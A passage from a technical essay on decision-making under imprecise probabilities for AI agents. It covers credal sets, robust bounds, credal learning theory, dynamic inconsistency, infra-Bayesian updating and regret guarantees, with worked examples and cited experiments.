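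The 95% confidence level means that if many teams each carried out 150 inspections and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true $p$. Saying that $p$ has a 95% chance of lying between 0.20 and 0.34 would require a prior. The confidence level also doesn't mean that the decision will turn out well 95% of the time. If $p$ is 0.3, the agent meets a faulty machine on three runs in ten and loses 10 points each time. The bound of 36 holds for slightly more than 95% of teams, because it fails only when $p$ lies above the interval, which happens to about one team in forty. But the confidence level doesn't limit how far above the interval $p$ may lie, and both the interval and the bound assume that the inspected machines resemble the ones the agent will run.

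An agent that relies on many intervals also needs more confidence in each. If it uses 100 independent 95% intervals, the chance that all of them contain the truth is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%. To be 95% sure of all of them, it needs about 99.95% confidence in each, which makes the intervals roughly 1.8 times as wide.

Sets of probabilities matter most when the data contain no failures yet. If a stretch of road causes a crash on one crossing in ten, there is a 59% chance that five crossings produce no crash, which makes the estimated frequency zero. The credal set with a threshold of 0.15 still runs from 0 to 0.32. Löhr and colleagues tested this in a simulated driving task with a safe detour and a shortcut that ends in a crash on about 27% of drives. An agent that maximised expected reward under the estimated frequencies always took the shortcut. A second agent, which considered the average of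 its worst outcomes, took the shortcut as long as the data contained no crash. A third applied the same criterion to every probability in its credal set and never crashed. It needed the focus on bad outcomes as well as the set, because the shortcut has the higher expected reward even counting the crashes. An agent that applied maximin to expected reward would therefore take the shortcut once there was enough data to estimate the crash probability precisely.

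### A margin around a best guess

Sometimes the engineers have a single reference distribution $P_0$ and only a rough idea of how wrong it could be. A contamination model contains every mixture $(1-\varepsilon)P_0+\varepsilon Q$, where $Q$ can be any distribution at all. The lower expectation is then

$$\underline E(f)=(1-\varepsilon)\,E_{P_0}(f)+\varepsilon\min_\omega f(\omega).$$

If the probability of a fault under $P_0$ is 0.2, proceeding at full power has an expected value of 60. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, its lower expectation is $0.9\times60-0.1\times100=44$.

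A total variation ball contains every distribution that differs from $P_0$ by at most $r$ in the probability of any event. With $r=0.1$, the probability of a fault can be as high as 0.3, and the lower expectation of proceeding is 40.

Neither model accounts for how similar two outcomes are. Wasserstein distance does, because it measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a model predicts that a robot will arrive after exactly 30 minutes. If the robot always takes 32, the Wasserstein distance is 2 minutes, but the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, because the two distributions share no outcome. If the robot is instead 200 minutes late on one trip in a hundred and on time otherwise, the Wasserstein distance is still 2 minutes, but the total variation distance is only 0.01. A Wasserstein ball therefore suits common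 small errors, and a total variation ball suits rare large ones.

When the set is a ball of distributions, someone has to choose its radius. Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Credal Learning*, object that the radius comes from outside the data and that the worst distribution in the ball often corresponds to nothing recognisable in the world. Designers can calibrate the radius instead of guessing it. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) describes a ball around a small model's output, with a radius that the designer sets in advance by comparing the small model with a larger one. This avoids the need for labelled data, but errors in the larger model can carry over into the radius.

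### Asking an expert

An expert who won't name a probability may still accept bounds on it. Suppose a lift engineer thinks that, when the lift stalls, the motor is to blame with probability at least 0.3, the door with probability at least 0.2, and the power supply with probability at most 0.4. Each judgement is a linear inequality, and the distributions that satisfy all three form a credal set. The set can imply tighter bounds than the expert stated. Here the lower probability of "motor or door" is 0.6, although the engineer's lower bounds for the two add up to only 0.5.

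If one expert puts the probability of a fault between 0.1 and 0.3 and another puts it between 0.2 and 0.5, the designer can keep only the overlap, 0.2 to 0.3, which contains the true probability only if both experts are right. The agent then proceeds at full power. The designer can instead keep everything from 0.1 to 0.5, which contains the true probability if either expert is right, and the agent then asks a human. Neither range has a confidence level, so the only way to check the experts is to compare their past bounds with what happened.

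### Several training sets

*Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana et al., 2024) studies a learner that has data from several sources, such as hospitals, and must now work at a new one. One of its proposals for building the set of probabilities is to fit a distribution to each source, contaminate each distribution, and take the smallest convex set that contains the results.

Another of their constructions gives each outcome a minimum probability, equal to its lowest frequency among the data sets in which it occurs. In their example, the first data set has three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the second has six 5s and two 6s. The minimum probabilities are 1/3 for a 4, 1/3 for a 5 and 1/4 for a 6. The construction also requires the probability of a 5 or a 6 to be at least 2/3, so the probability of a 4 must be exactly 1/3. But the second data set contains no 4s, so its frequencies lie outside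 the resulting set. A set built from several sources doesn't necessarily contain the distribution of each source, let alone that of a new one.

The theory itself assumes that the new distribution $P$ belongs to the set. The learner takes $n$ examples from $P$ and picks, from a finite class of predictors, the predictor $\hat h$ that makes the fewest mistakes on them. Give it a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a mistake, and write $A_P(\hat h)$ for its expected reward, which is its accuracy. If some predictor in the class is perfect under $P$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

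$$A_P(\hat h)\ge 1-\epsilon,\qquad A_Q(\hat h)\ge 1-\epsilon-\eta\quad\text{for every other }Q\text{ in the set}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the diameter of the set, the largest total variation distance between any two of its members. It appears in the bound because "$\hat h$ makes a mistake" is a single event, so its probabilities under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most $\eta$. With 1,000 predictors, 1,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, a classical bound gives $\epsilon=(\ln1000+\ln20)/1000\approx0.01$. The accuracy is then at least 99% under $P$, and at least 79% under every member of a set of diameter 0.2.

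Caprio and colleagues obtain a smaller $\epsilon$ by counting, roughly, only the predictors that err under some extreme point of the set. Most predictors err under at least one, so the improvement may be slight. They also prove versions that don't require a perfect predictor, in which the benchmark is the best predictor in the class under $P$. They leave proving that the set contains $P$ to future work.

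Later work has explained the diameter better than it has justified that assumption. Venkatesh and colleagues build the set from pairs of a population and a labeller, such as a hospital's patients and a doctor who reads their scans. If the populations differ by at most 0.2 in total variation, and no two doctors disagree on more than 10% of any hospital's patients, the diameter lies between 0.2 and 0.3. When there is only one population, the diameter equals the highest rate of disagreement between two doctors, which a hospital can measure. Two doctors may agree on nearly all the patients at one hospital but disagree often at another that sees more borderline cases, so the first hospital's records understate the uncertainty at the second. The bound also no longer applies if a third hospital falls outside every mixture of the first two.

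*Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) uses the same approach for annotators who give bounds instead of labels. If the true distribution of labels satisfies the bounds for almost every input, a predictor's true performance lies between its worst and best values over the set of probabilities.

### Do learned sets contain the truth?

Credal predictors are machine learning models that output a set of distributions for each input. Their coverage is the share of inputs for which the set contains the true distribution of labels. Researchers can't measure coverage with ordinary data sets, which give one label per input, so they use data sets in which many people label each input and treat the distribution of those labels as the true one.

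*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) tested three methods this way, each with ten neural networks. The table gives the coverage of the smallest convex set containing the ten predictions, with the average width of a class's probability interval in brackets.

| Data set | Credal ensembling | Relative likelihood | Credal wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiceBone | 3.1% (0.12) | 3.5% (0.16) | 2.3% (0.14) |
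| QualityMRI | 26.7% (0.13) | 83.3% (0.67) | 23.3% (0.13) |
| Synthetic | 23.0% (0.12) | 4.9% (0.09) | 21.3% (0.12) |

These are poor results for anyone who wants a guarantee. Only one figure exceeds 30%, and it comes from intervals too wide to help much in choosing between two classes. Part of the shortfall may come from how coverage is measured. When all annotators agree, the "true" distribution gives one label a probability of 1, so ten networks that each give that label 0.97 count as a miss. But a designer who needs the set to contain the truth has to allow for such cases too, so they don't excuse coverage of 3%.

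The low figures make sense because networks trained on the same data tend to make similar predictions, so their spread reflects the training procedure more than the evidence. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Mohr and colleagues (2025) make the predictions more varied by starting each network with extreme confidence in a different class and stopping its training at a different relative likelihood. Lowering the relative likelihood threshold raises coverage and widens the sets. Their method reached high coverage on data where standard ensembles had low coverage.

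*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) reports sets of answers that included the correct one for 86–91% of questions when the model also saw the relevant passage. On one group of questions with corrupted passages, the figure was still 73–76%, compared with 5–35% for equally large sets from a standard model. These figures measure how often a set includes the right answer, which is useful if the aim is to avoid missing it, but the probability given to that answer can still be badly wrong.

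Conformal prediction produces sets of answers that provably contain the right label at a chosen rate, say 90%, on average over inputs. The designer holds back some labelled examples as calibration data and uses them to enlarge the sets until they reach that rate. In the synthetic data of Hofman and colleagues, four conformal methods reached about 90% on average, but only 61–64% of individual inputs had a set with at least a 90% chance of containing the label. More careful design can't fully close this gap. Colombo (2026) notes in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* that no method with finite calibration data can ensure the chosen rate at every input for every possible distribution.

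Sets of distributions (credal sets) could help here if they were reliable. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) shows how to turn credal sets that contain the true label distribution into the smallest sets of labels with the required coverage at each input. If the credal sets might not contain it, the method needs calibration data with known label distributions, which few applications have.

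### Too narrow or too wide

The guarantee holds only if the set contains the true distribution, but a set that contains every distribution guarantees nothing useful. Suppose the set puts the probability of a fault at no more than 0.34, but it is really 0.38. Proceeding partly then earns 33.4 on average, less than the guaranteed 36.2. In general, if some member of the set is within total variation distance $d$ of the true distribution, the shortfall is at most $d$ times the gap between the best and worst rewards. A small error in the set is therefore tolerable when the stakes are modest. If the worst outcome is a catastrophe, the shortfall can outweigh the benefit of the guarantee even when $d$ is small.

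A credal set can also be too wide. Designers often use a set's width to detect unfamiliar inputs. In 2025, Löhr and colleagues trained networks on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested whether the width of their sets distinguished pictures of house numbers from familiar ones. The networks scored 0.95 with the narrowest sets and 0.58 with the widest, where 0.5 is chance, because the widest sets were wide for familiar pictures too. A better set is narrow where data are plentiful and wide elsewhere. Löhr and colleagues came closer to this in 2026 by counting only the training examples that resemble the input. When they corrupted images of blood cells more heavily, their sets widened as accuracy fell, while the sets from older methods hardly changed.

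Under maximin, the agent judges each action by the worst case within the set, so it need not act as if it lived in the worst conceivable world, despite a common worry that it must. If 40 of 150 inspections found faults, for example, the set excludes a world in which every machine is faulty. The worst case may also depend on the action, since the worst distribution for a bet on blue is the best one for a bet on yellow.

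Critics go further and argue that any set wide enough to reflect real-world uncertainty will include, for every available action, a probability distribution under which that action leads to disaster. This worry is misplaced for a machine with an inspection record, but I see no general answer to it for an agent with open-ended tasks and no reliable data. A partial remedy is to give the agent an option whose consequences people understand well, such as asking for help.

 

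### Where to draw the line

A designer who uses a credal set assigns probabilities to some unknowns and leaves others open. Critics object that this choice is arbitrary, and it can affect what the agent does. Suppose the machine came from one of two factories, with fault rates of 0.1 and 0.4, and nobody knows which. If a designer gives the factories even odds, the fault probability is 0.25 and the agent proceeds at full power. If a second designer accepts the two rates but assigns no probabilities to the factories, the agent proceeds partly. If a third distrusts the rates too and allows any fault probability, the agent asks a human.

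One reply is that the line should depend on the evidence. The fault rates rest on inspection counts, while nothing comparable supports even odds on the factory, which favours the second designer. But evidence comes in degrees, so this won't settle every case. The line is clearer where another party makes a choice, as Omega did when it picked the question after foreseeing the bet. Whatever that party controls should be left open, because it could exploit a fixed probability for its choice.

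A Bayesian also has to choose which unknowns get probabilities. They choose all of them, and then have to defend the weights. Critics reply that general theorems support maximising expected utility with a single distribution, and that they know of no equally compelling argument for sets. But those theorems don't determine which distribution to use, just as Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't determine which set to use.

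The same complaint applies to the exact edge of the set. If the upper limit on the probability of a fault rises from 0.42 to 0.44, the agent switches from proceeding partly to asking, but its guaranteed expected reward falls only from 30.6 to 30.

For a guarantee, the division serves only to state the conditions under which the proof holds. The second designer can promise an expected reward of at least 32 whichever factory built the machine, provided the two fault rates are right. Someone who doubts the rates can allow a wider range of rates and recompute the bound. This is a good way to defend a published claim about an agent, but it is less helpful to someone deciding what to believe about the factory.

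## Updating a set of probabilities without reversing earlier plans

A guarantee covers a whole policy, including what the agent will do after observations it has not yet made. But an agent usually updates its beliefs and chooses again at each step. If it has a single distribution, follows Bayes' rule and maximises expected value, its later choices match the best policy it could have picked at the start. An agent with a credal set may depart from the policy it originally chose, in which case the guarantee it computed for that policy no longer applies to its behaviour.

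### Conditioning every distribution

When the agent observes an event $L$, Bayes' rule gives every event $A$ the new probability $P(A\cap L)/P(L)$. Member-by-member conditioning applies this rule to each distribution in the credal set and discards any that gave $L$ a probability of 0. Economists also call this method full Bayesian updating, and *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* contains axioms that lead to it.

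Evidence usually narrows the set, but it can also leave it unchanged or widen it. Suppose a coin has an unknown chance of heads, and the set contains every prior in a standard family, the beta distributions. After a hundred heads in a row, the probability of another head still ranges from 0 to 1, an effect philosophers call inertia. It happens because some priors in the set put so much weight on tails that a hundred heads barely change them.

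Dilation is the case in which evidence widens the set. Someone tosses a fair coin and, independently, a second coin whose chance of heads $q$ could be anything from 0 to 1. The agent hears only whether the two coins match. They match with probability $\tfrac12q+\tfrac12(1-q)=\tfrac12$ whatever $q$ is, so the probability that the fair coin landed heads, given a match, is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\,q}{\tfrac12}=q.$$

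Given a mismatch, the probability that the fair coin landed heads is $1-q$. Either report turns a probability of exactly 1/2 into one that ranges from 0 to 1, and the agent knows this before it hears the report. This is defensible as a description of belief, since the meaning of the report depends on the unknown $q$, but it causes trouble for decisions. A bet that costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the fair coin landed heads has an expected gain of 0.1 before the report, and a policy of taking the bet after either report guarantees the same expected gain. But once the agent has conditioned on the report, the bet's lower expectation is −0.4, so a maximin agent turns it down.

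### A plan reversed in Ellsberg's urn

In Ellsberg's urn example, the agent switches from one bet to another. A third of the marbles are red, a fraction $t$ are black (blue in the earlier version), and the remaining $2/3-t$ are yellow, where $t$ can be anything from 0 to 2/3. Someone draws a marble. If it is yellow, the agent receives 1. Otherwise, the agent learns that it is not yellow, bets on red or black, and receives 1 if the bet is right.

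Before the draw, the plan to bet on black wins if the marble is yellow or black, which has probability $(2/3-t)+t=2/3$. The plan to bet on red wins with probability $1/3+(2/3-t)=1-t$, which could be as low as 1/3. Maximin therefore selects black. Then the agent hears "not yellow" and conditions each distribution:

$$P(\text{black}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{t}{1/3+t},\qquad P(\text{red}\mid\text{not yellow})=\frac{1/3}{1/3+t}.$$

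The probability of black now ranges from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of red from 1/3 to 1. The lower expectation is 0 for a bet on black and 1/3 for a bet on red, so the agent bets on red.

Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency, because the agent abandons the plan it judged best. The report can't have surprised it, since it knew from the start that it would bet only after hearing "not yellow". Because it always switches, its real policy is to bet on red, which guarantees only a 1/3 probability of winning. Choosing a colour without hearing the report would guarantee 2/3, so an agent that foresees the switch should be willing to give up almost 1/3 in probability of winning to avoid the report.

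Conditioning goes wrong here because it considers only the colours that are still possible, which drops the yellow prize from the calculation. The yellow prize and the bet on black hedge each other, since in the worst case for black, $t=0$, two thirds of the marbles are yellow.

### Keeping the value of excluded branches

Infra-Bayesianism keeps a record of what the excluded branches were worth. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, give the update for finite problems. An a-measure is a pair $(\lambda\mu,b)$, where $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda\ge0$ is a scale factor and $b\ge0$ is a constant called the offset. It assigns a reward function $f$ the value $\lambda E_\mu[f]+b$, and the agent takes the lowest value over all the a-measures in its set. An ordinary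 credal set has $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$ throughout. After an observation, each a-measure changes as follows:

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\ \mapsto\ \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b+\lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big).$$

The function $L$ equals 1 on histories consistent with the observation and 0 on the rest. Multiplying $\mu$ by $L$ keeps the probabilities of the consistent histories and sets the others to 0, without yet rescaling anything. The function $g$ gives the total reward of each complete history, and $\mu((1-L)g)$ is the part of the expected reward from the excluded histories. The update adds that part, multiplied by $\lambda$, to the offset.

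In the urn, each value of $t$ starts as an a-measure with $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$. Learning that the ball is not yellow leaves a weight of 1/3 on red and $t$ on black. Yellow had probability $2/3-t$ and paid 1, so the offset $b$ becomes $2/3-t$. A bet on black is then worth $t+(2/3-t)$ and a bet on red is worth $1/3+(2/3-t)$, the same as before the draw.

| | Black, for a given $t$ | Black, lowest | Red, for a given $t$ | Red, lowest |
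|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | $2/3$ | 2/3 | $1-t$ | 1/3 |
| After "not yellow", by conditioning | $t/(1/3+t)$ | 0 | $(1/3)/(1/3+t)$ | 1/3 |
| After "not yellow", by the infra-Bayesian update | $2/3$ | 2/3 | $1-t$ | 1/3 |

In general, if the agent's further choices earn $f$ on the surviving histories, the updated value is $b+\lambda\mu((1-L)g)+\lambda\mu(Lf)$. This is the value the a-measure initially assigned to the complete policy that earns $g$ outside $L$ and $f$ inside it. The agent therefore ranks its remaining options as it originally ranked the corresponding policies.

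A final step shifts and rescales the values so that a sure reward of 0 is worth 0 and a sure reward of 1 is worth 1. This does not change the ranking, and the urn's values already meet this condition. If the set contains a single distribution, the shift removes the offset and the rescaling divides by the probability of $L$, which gives Bayes' rule.

The 2/3 for black is the value of the whole plan, not the probability of winning from this point on, which could be 0 if the urn has no black marbles.

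Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993) gives an equivalent rule, stated in terms of preferences instead of a-measures. To compare two acts after an observation, the agent extends both with the same act on the event that the observation ruled out, then compares the results using its original preferences. Wang (2003) reports a restriction that Gilboa and Schmeidler found for Choquet expected utility, a related theory in which the weights on events need not add up as probabilities do. For the updated preferences to fit this theory too, the agent must treat the excluded event as having yielded either the best or the worst possible outcome.

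Because the prize for drawing yellow from the urn is the highest possible amount, the update gives the same values as a maximum likelihood rule, which keeps only the distributions that made the evidence most probable. "Not yellow" is most probable at $t=2/3$, where a bet on black wins with probability 2/3 and a bet on red wins with probability 1/3.

### The price of consistency

Suppose yellow had paid some amount $y$ between 0 and 1. After "not yellow", the infra-Bayesian update gives a lowest value of $2y/3$ for black and $1/3$ for red, so the agent bets on black if $y$ is more than 1/2 and on red if it is less. Two agents with the same urn, evidence and remaining bets can therefore choose differently because of a prize that neither can now receive.

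Many decision theorists consider this irrational because they think only what can still happen should affect a choice. The economist Mark Machina argued in 1989 that this objection assumes its conclusion when applied to agents whose preferences link one branch to another, since such an agent accepted the risk in one branch partly because of what it could gain in another. His reply works well for a designer who chooses a policy before the draw and wants its guarantee to hold, but it is less persuasive to someone who has already heard "not yellow" and wants the best odds on this marble.

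Intermediate prizes also show why a-measures are needed. With $y=1/2$, and before any rescaling, the updated set assigns a value of 1/2 to a sure reward of 1/2, but only 2/3 to a sure reward of 1. Any credal set, even a rescaled one, would assign the larger reward exactly twice the value of the smaller, so no credal set can represent what the agent has to remember.

The agent must also know what it would have earned in branches it never reached, and a mistake about those payoffs can change what it does now. If it believes that yellow would have paid 1, when yellow would actually have paid nothing, it bets on black. The true lower expectation of that policy is 0, while that of betting on red is 1/3.

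### Elga's argument from two bets

Some philosophers think that problems with sequences of choices count against using sets of probabilities at all. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, considers an agent who learns in advance that she will be offered two bets on a proposition $H$ in succession. Bet A loses $10 if $H$ is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if $H$ is true and loses $10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so rejecting both is worse whether or not $H$ is true. An agent with a single probability $p$ for $H$ never rejects both, because A is attractive when $p$ is below 0.6 and B is attractive when $p$ is above 0.4.

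If the agent's probability for $H$ ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of A ranges from −5 to 12.5, and that of B from −7.5 to 10. Rules that let her accept or reject each bet also let her reject both, which Elga thinks no perfectly rational agent would do. He admits he has no further argument for this premise, and Levi had already accepted the opposite view. A stricter rule could require her to bet as if $p$ were 0.45, the midpoint of the range. But then a ticket that pays $100 if $H$ is true is worth exactly $45 to her, and Elga objects that evidence too vague to support a single probability should not commit her to such an exact price.

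The argument fails against maximin if the agent looks ahead. If she accepts A, she will also accept B, because A alone has a lower expectation of −5 and adding B guarantees a gain of $5. If she rejects A, she will also reject B, which has a lower expectation of −7.5 on its own, and end with nothing. She therefore accepts A and then B. Sahlin and Weirich defended maximin against Elga in *Unsharp sharpness*, and he conceded the point in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). He added that maximin agents will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, as the agent with the urn would. This criticism applies to maximin combined with member-by-member conditioning. An infra-Bayesian agent would pay nothing to avoid the report, because hearing it doesn't change the bet.

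Others attack Elga's assumptions. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that they are too strong and that an agent with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. Roberts (2013), in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence*, holds that Elga's argument fails if imprecise credence is a kind of vagueness. Every precise probability between 0.1 and 0.8 favours at least one of the two bets, so it could be definite that the agent should take at least one bet but vague which. Roberts's view may be right about rationality, but it doesn't specify which bet a machine should take.

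An agent can also judge each choice by the sequence it completes, as the maximin agent did when she added B to A. Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance*, point out that this requires her to remember her earlier choices. A Bayesian with a single distribution avoids sure losses even if she has forgotten what she chose before. The search for a better decision rule continues. Bradley, in *A counterexample to three imprecise decision theories*, finds that when choices come in sequence, a preference for known odds is hard to justify under any of the rules discussed by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud.

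### What slow updating costs

An agent with a wide set of probabilities may also learn too slowly. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis test this with a simulated betting game in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*. A coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads. In each game, the player sees four tosses and may bet on the fifth at a random price $\delta$ between 0 and 1. A bet on heads wins $1-\delta$ or loses $\delta$, a bet on tails wins $\delta$ or loses $1-\delta$, and abstaining pays 0. A player with a probability $p$ for heads should bet on heads if $p>\delta$ and on tails if $p<\delta$. Each test consists of 1,000 games with the same coin, whose chance of heads is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the player remembers all the tosses.

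The standard Bayesian, whom the researchers call Stan, predicts tosses as the agent in Gelb's coin example did, with a probability of $(h+1)/(n+2)$ for heads after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses. The imprecise players condition a set of priors, which puts the probability between

$$\frac{h+1}{n+100}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{h+99}{n+100}.$$

After 24 heads in 25 tosses, Stan's probability of heads is 0.93, while the imprecise players' probabilities range from 0.2 to 0.984. At a price of 0.55, Stan bets on heads. A maximin player abstains because the lowest expected payoff across the range is −0.35 for a bet on heads and −0.434 for a bet on tails.

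None of the nine decision rules for the imprecise players did better than Stan with any coin, and all did worse when the coin was strongly biased. Stan also had net losses less often, because its early winnings offset later losses. *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (2024) presents this as a choice between representing ignorance faithfully and deciding well.

Faster updating has not removed the gap so far. *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions* (Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues, 2024) compares conditioning with Dempster's rule in 1,000 tests per coin. Dempster's rule narrows the range slightly faster, giving 0.206 to 0.976 after 24 heads in 25 tosses, but the two methods produced practically identical results under every decision rule. With a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, Stan bet on heads in about 899 games out of 1,000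 and on tails in 101. The maximin player, which did worst under either method, bet on heads in 830 and on tails in 93, and abstained in 77. The best imprecise player used the Hurwicz rule with a weight of 3/4 on the best case.

The maximin player abstains when the price falls inside its range, whose width is $98/(n+100)$. These widths add up to about 77 over the 1,000 games, which explains the 77 abstentions. The 100 in the denominator means that each prior in the set counts as much as 100 earlier tosses, whereas Stan's counts as much as two. A set of priors worth two tosses each could also start with a range of 0.01 to 0.99, but its width would be $1.96/(n+2)$, and a maximin player would abstain in about three games. Much of the cost therefore seems to come from the weight of the chosen priors, and a single prior with that much weight would also adjust slowly.

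In 2025, Peden and colleagues tested two other update rules. One, Alpha Cut, discards any distribution that gave the evidence less than $\alpha$ times the highest probability that any member of the set gave it. With $\alpha=0.75$ and the same Hurwicz rule, it showed no statistically significant advantage over conditioning. Oddly, an agent that started with a range of 0 to 1 moved to 0.75 to 1 after a single head, which rules out a fair coin, and its range was the same after 200 heads. After three heads and one tail, an agent using the rule would pay 0.6 for a ticket on heads and 0.6 for a ticket on tails, although the two tickets together can return only 1.

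The stuck range depends on how the researchers apply the cut. They compare the probabilities that the distributions give to a single toss. If they instead compared the probabilities of the whole record, as in the relative likelihood sets built from inspection counts, only coins with a chance of heads of at least 0.9986 would remain after 200 heads in a row.

The other rule, Calibration, takes a confidence interval for the chance of heads as the range of probabilities. The version that used the Hurwicz rule and 50% confidence intervals matched Stan even when it began with a range of 0 to 1, but a 50% interval is a poor basis for a guarantee. Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis (2023), in *Making decisions with evidential probability and objective Bayesian calibration inductive logics*, had also found that only particular confidence thresholds and decision rules match the Bayesian. An agent using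 Calibration can also accept a series of bets that together ensure a loss, unless it takes its earlier choices into account.

All these tests favour Stan in one respect, because its hypotheses include the true coin. The players also bet one game at a time instead of choosing a policy for the whole test, so we can infer little about an infra-Bayesian agent from the results. The researchers scored average profit in a game where no bet can lose more than 1, so a cautious player has few chances to benefit from its caution.

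## What an infra-Bayesian agent can be guaranteed to learn

Stan beat the cautious players in those betting games partly because the coin was exactly as simple as he assumed. Infra-Bayesianism is meant for worlds where one part follows a rule the agent can learn and the rest is too complicated for any of its models. Its learning theory puts a lower limit on the reward an agent can earn in such a world.

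### A rule for every second bit

An agent could bet on the endless string of bits that Kosoy described on AXRP. Before each bit, the agent may name a value or pass. A correct bet scores 1, a wrong bet scores -1, and passing scores 0. The even-numbered bits follow one of 1,000 candidate rules, such as "all zeros" or "0, 1, 1, repeated forever", but the agent doesn't know which. The odd-numbered bits can be anything, including bits chosen by someone who has already seen the agent's bets.

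The agent can pass on every odd bit and, on every even bit, bet on what the majority of the rules not yet eliminated predict. A wrong bet eliminates at least half of those rules, and the true rule is never eliminated, so the agent makes at most nine wrong bets. Someone who knew the rule could guarantee a total of $N/2$ over $N$ bits. Each wrong bet leaves the agent 2 below that total, so it earns at least $N/2-18$. After a million bits, the agent has at least 499,982, compared with the 500,000 that someone who knew the rule could guarantee.

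A Bayesian who treated the odd bits as fair coin tosses would learn the rule just as fast. But if correct bets paid 1.10, he would bet on the odd bits too, as Bob did against Omega, and could lose all of those bets. His winnings would then fall from about $0.55N$ to about $0.05N$.

The agent also misses opportunities. If the odd bits all happen to be 1, someone who knew this could earn $N$, twice as much as the agent.

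### Laws in place of environments

An infra-Bayesian learner's hypotheses are sets of environments, expressed as crisp causal laws, whereas a Bayesian learner's are single environments. A policy running in one environment produces a probability distribution over destinies, which are infinite histories of actions and observations. A crisp causal law $\Lambda$ assigns to each policy $\pi$ a credal set $\Lambda(\pi)$ of such distributions. Such a law can be built from a set of environments by letting $\Lambda(\pi)$ contain the distributions $\pi$ produces in them, along with all mixtures and limits of those distributions. For the hospital robot, one law might contain every environment in which the lift stalls with a probability between 0.01 and 0.5 on each ride, whatever happened on earlier rides. The stalls could then depend on the weather, the caretaker's mood or the robot's own habits.

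Such a law is an infra-kernel. An ordinary kernel assigns a probability distribution to each input, as an image classifier does when it assigns probabilities to labels. An infra-kernel assigns an infradistribution instead, and it is crisp if the infradistribution is just a credal set. The agent needs general infradistributions, which are built from a-measures, when it updates, but the learning results below need only credal sets.

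The theory can treat every policy as deterministic. To randomize, an agent takes the action "consult the random number generator" and receives the output as an observation. A law can then allow for the generator being biased, or for someone else, such as Omega, who might predict its output.

Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$, between 0 and 1, and let $R_\gamma=(1-\gamma)\sum_t\gamma^t r_t$ be the total with a discount factor $\gamma<1$. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, the distant future carries nearly all the weight. The value of a policy under a law is its lower expectation, and its regret is the shortfall from the best policy for that law:

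$$V_\gamma(\pi,\Lambda)=\min_{P\in\Lambda(\pi)}E_P[R_\gamma],\qquad \mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\Lambda)=\max_{\pi'}V_\gamma(\pi',\Lambda)-V_\gamma(\pi,\Lambda).$$

The benchmark is therefore an agent who knows the law but has no idea which of the permitted distributions will occur.

If $\zeta$ is a prior that gives each law a weight, the infra-regret of $\pi$ is the weighted average $\sum_\Lambda\zeta(\Lambda)\,\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi,\Lambda)$. A policy that minimises it is infra-Bayes optimal. The weights determine how much regret the agent tolerates under each law. If the infra-regret is 0.001, the regret under a law with weight 0.1 is at most 0.01, and under a law with weight 0.001 it could be as high as 1. It makes sense to tolerate more regret under a complicated law, which takes longer to learn. Using these weights doesn't require believing that the world picked a law at random, so it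 is compatible with refusing to put probabilities on the environments inside a law.

A class of laws is learnable if some family of policies, one for each $\gamma$, has regret that tends to 0 under every law in the class as $\gamma$ tends to 1. If a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every law a positive weight, then infra-Bayes optimal policies learn it. The infra-regret of the family that learns the class tends to 0, and the optimal policies' infra-regret can't exceed it. Their regret under any one law is at most their infra-regret divided by that law's weight, so it also tends to 0.

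### What the guarantee promises

Suppose the true environment $\theta$ is one of those that the law $\Lambda$ permits, and $\Lambda$ belongs to a class that the policies $\pi_\gamma$ learn. The distribution that $\theta$ produces under $\pi_\gamma$ is then a member of $\Lambda(\pi_\gamma)$, so its expected reward is at least the lower expectation, and

$$E_\theta^{\pi_\gamma}[R_\gamma]\ \ge\ \max_{\pi}V_\gamma(\pi,\Lambda)-\mathrm{Reg}_\gamma(\pi_\gamma,\Lambda),$$

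where the last term tends to 0. In the long run, the agent earns at least what someone who knew the law could have guaranteed.

When an environment satisfies several laws, the inequality holds for each of them. As Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, the agent's average reward is therefore comparable to the highest of the guaranteed values, or better. This partly answers the complaint that the agent misses easy money. If the bettor's class also contains laws that combine a rule for the even bits with "the odd bits are all 1", the bettor's long-run guarantee doubles when the odd bits really are all 1, but the larger class takes longer to learn.

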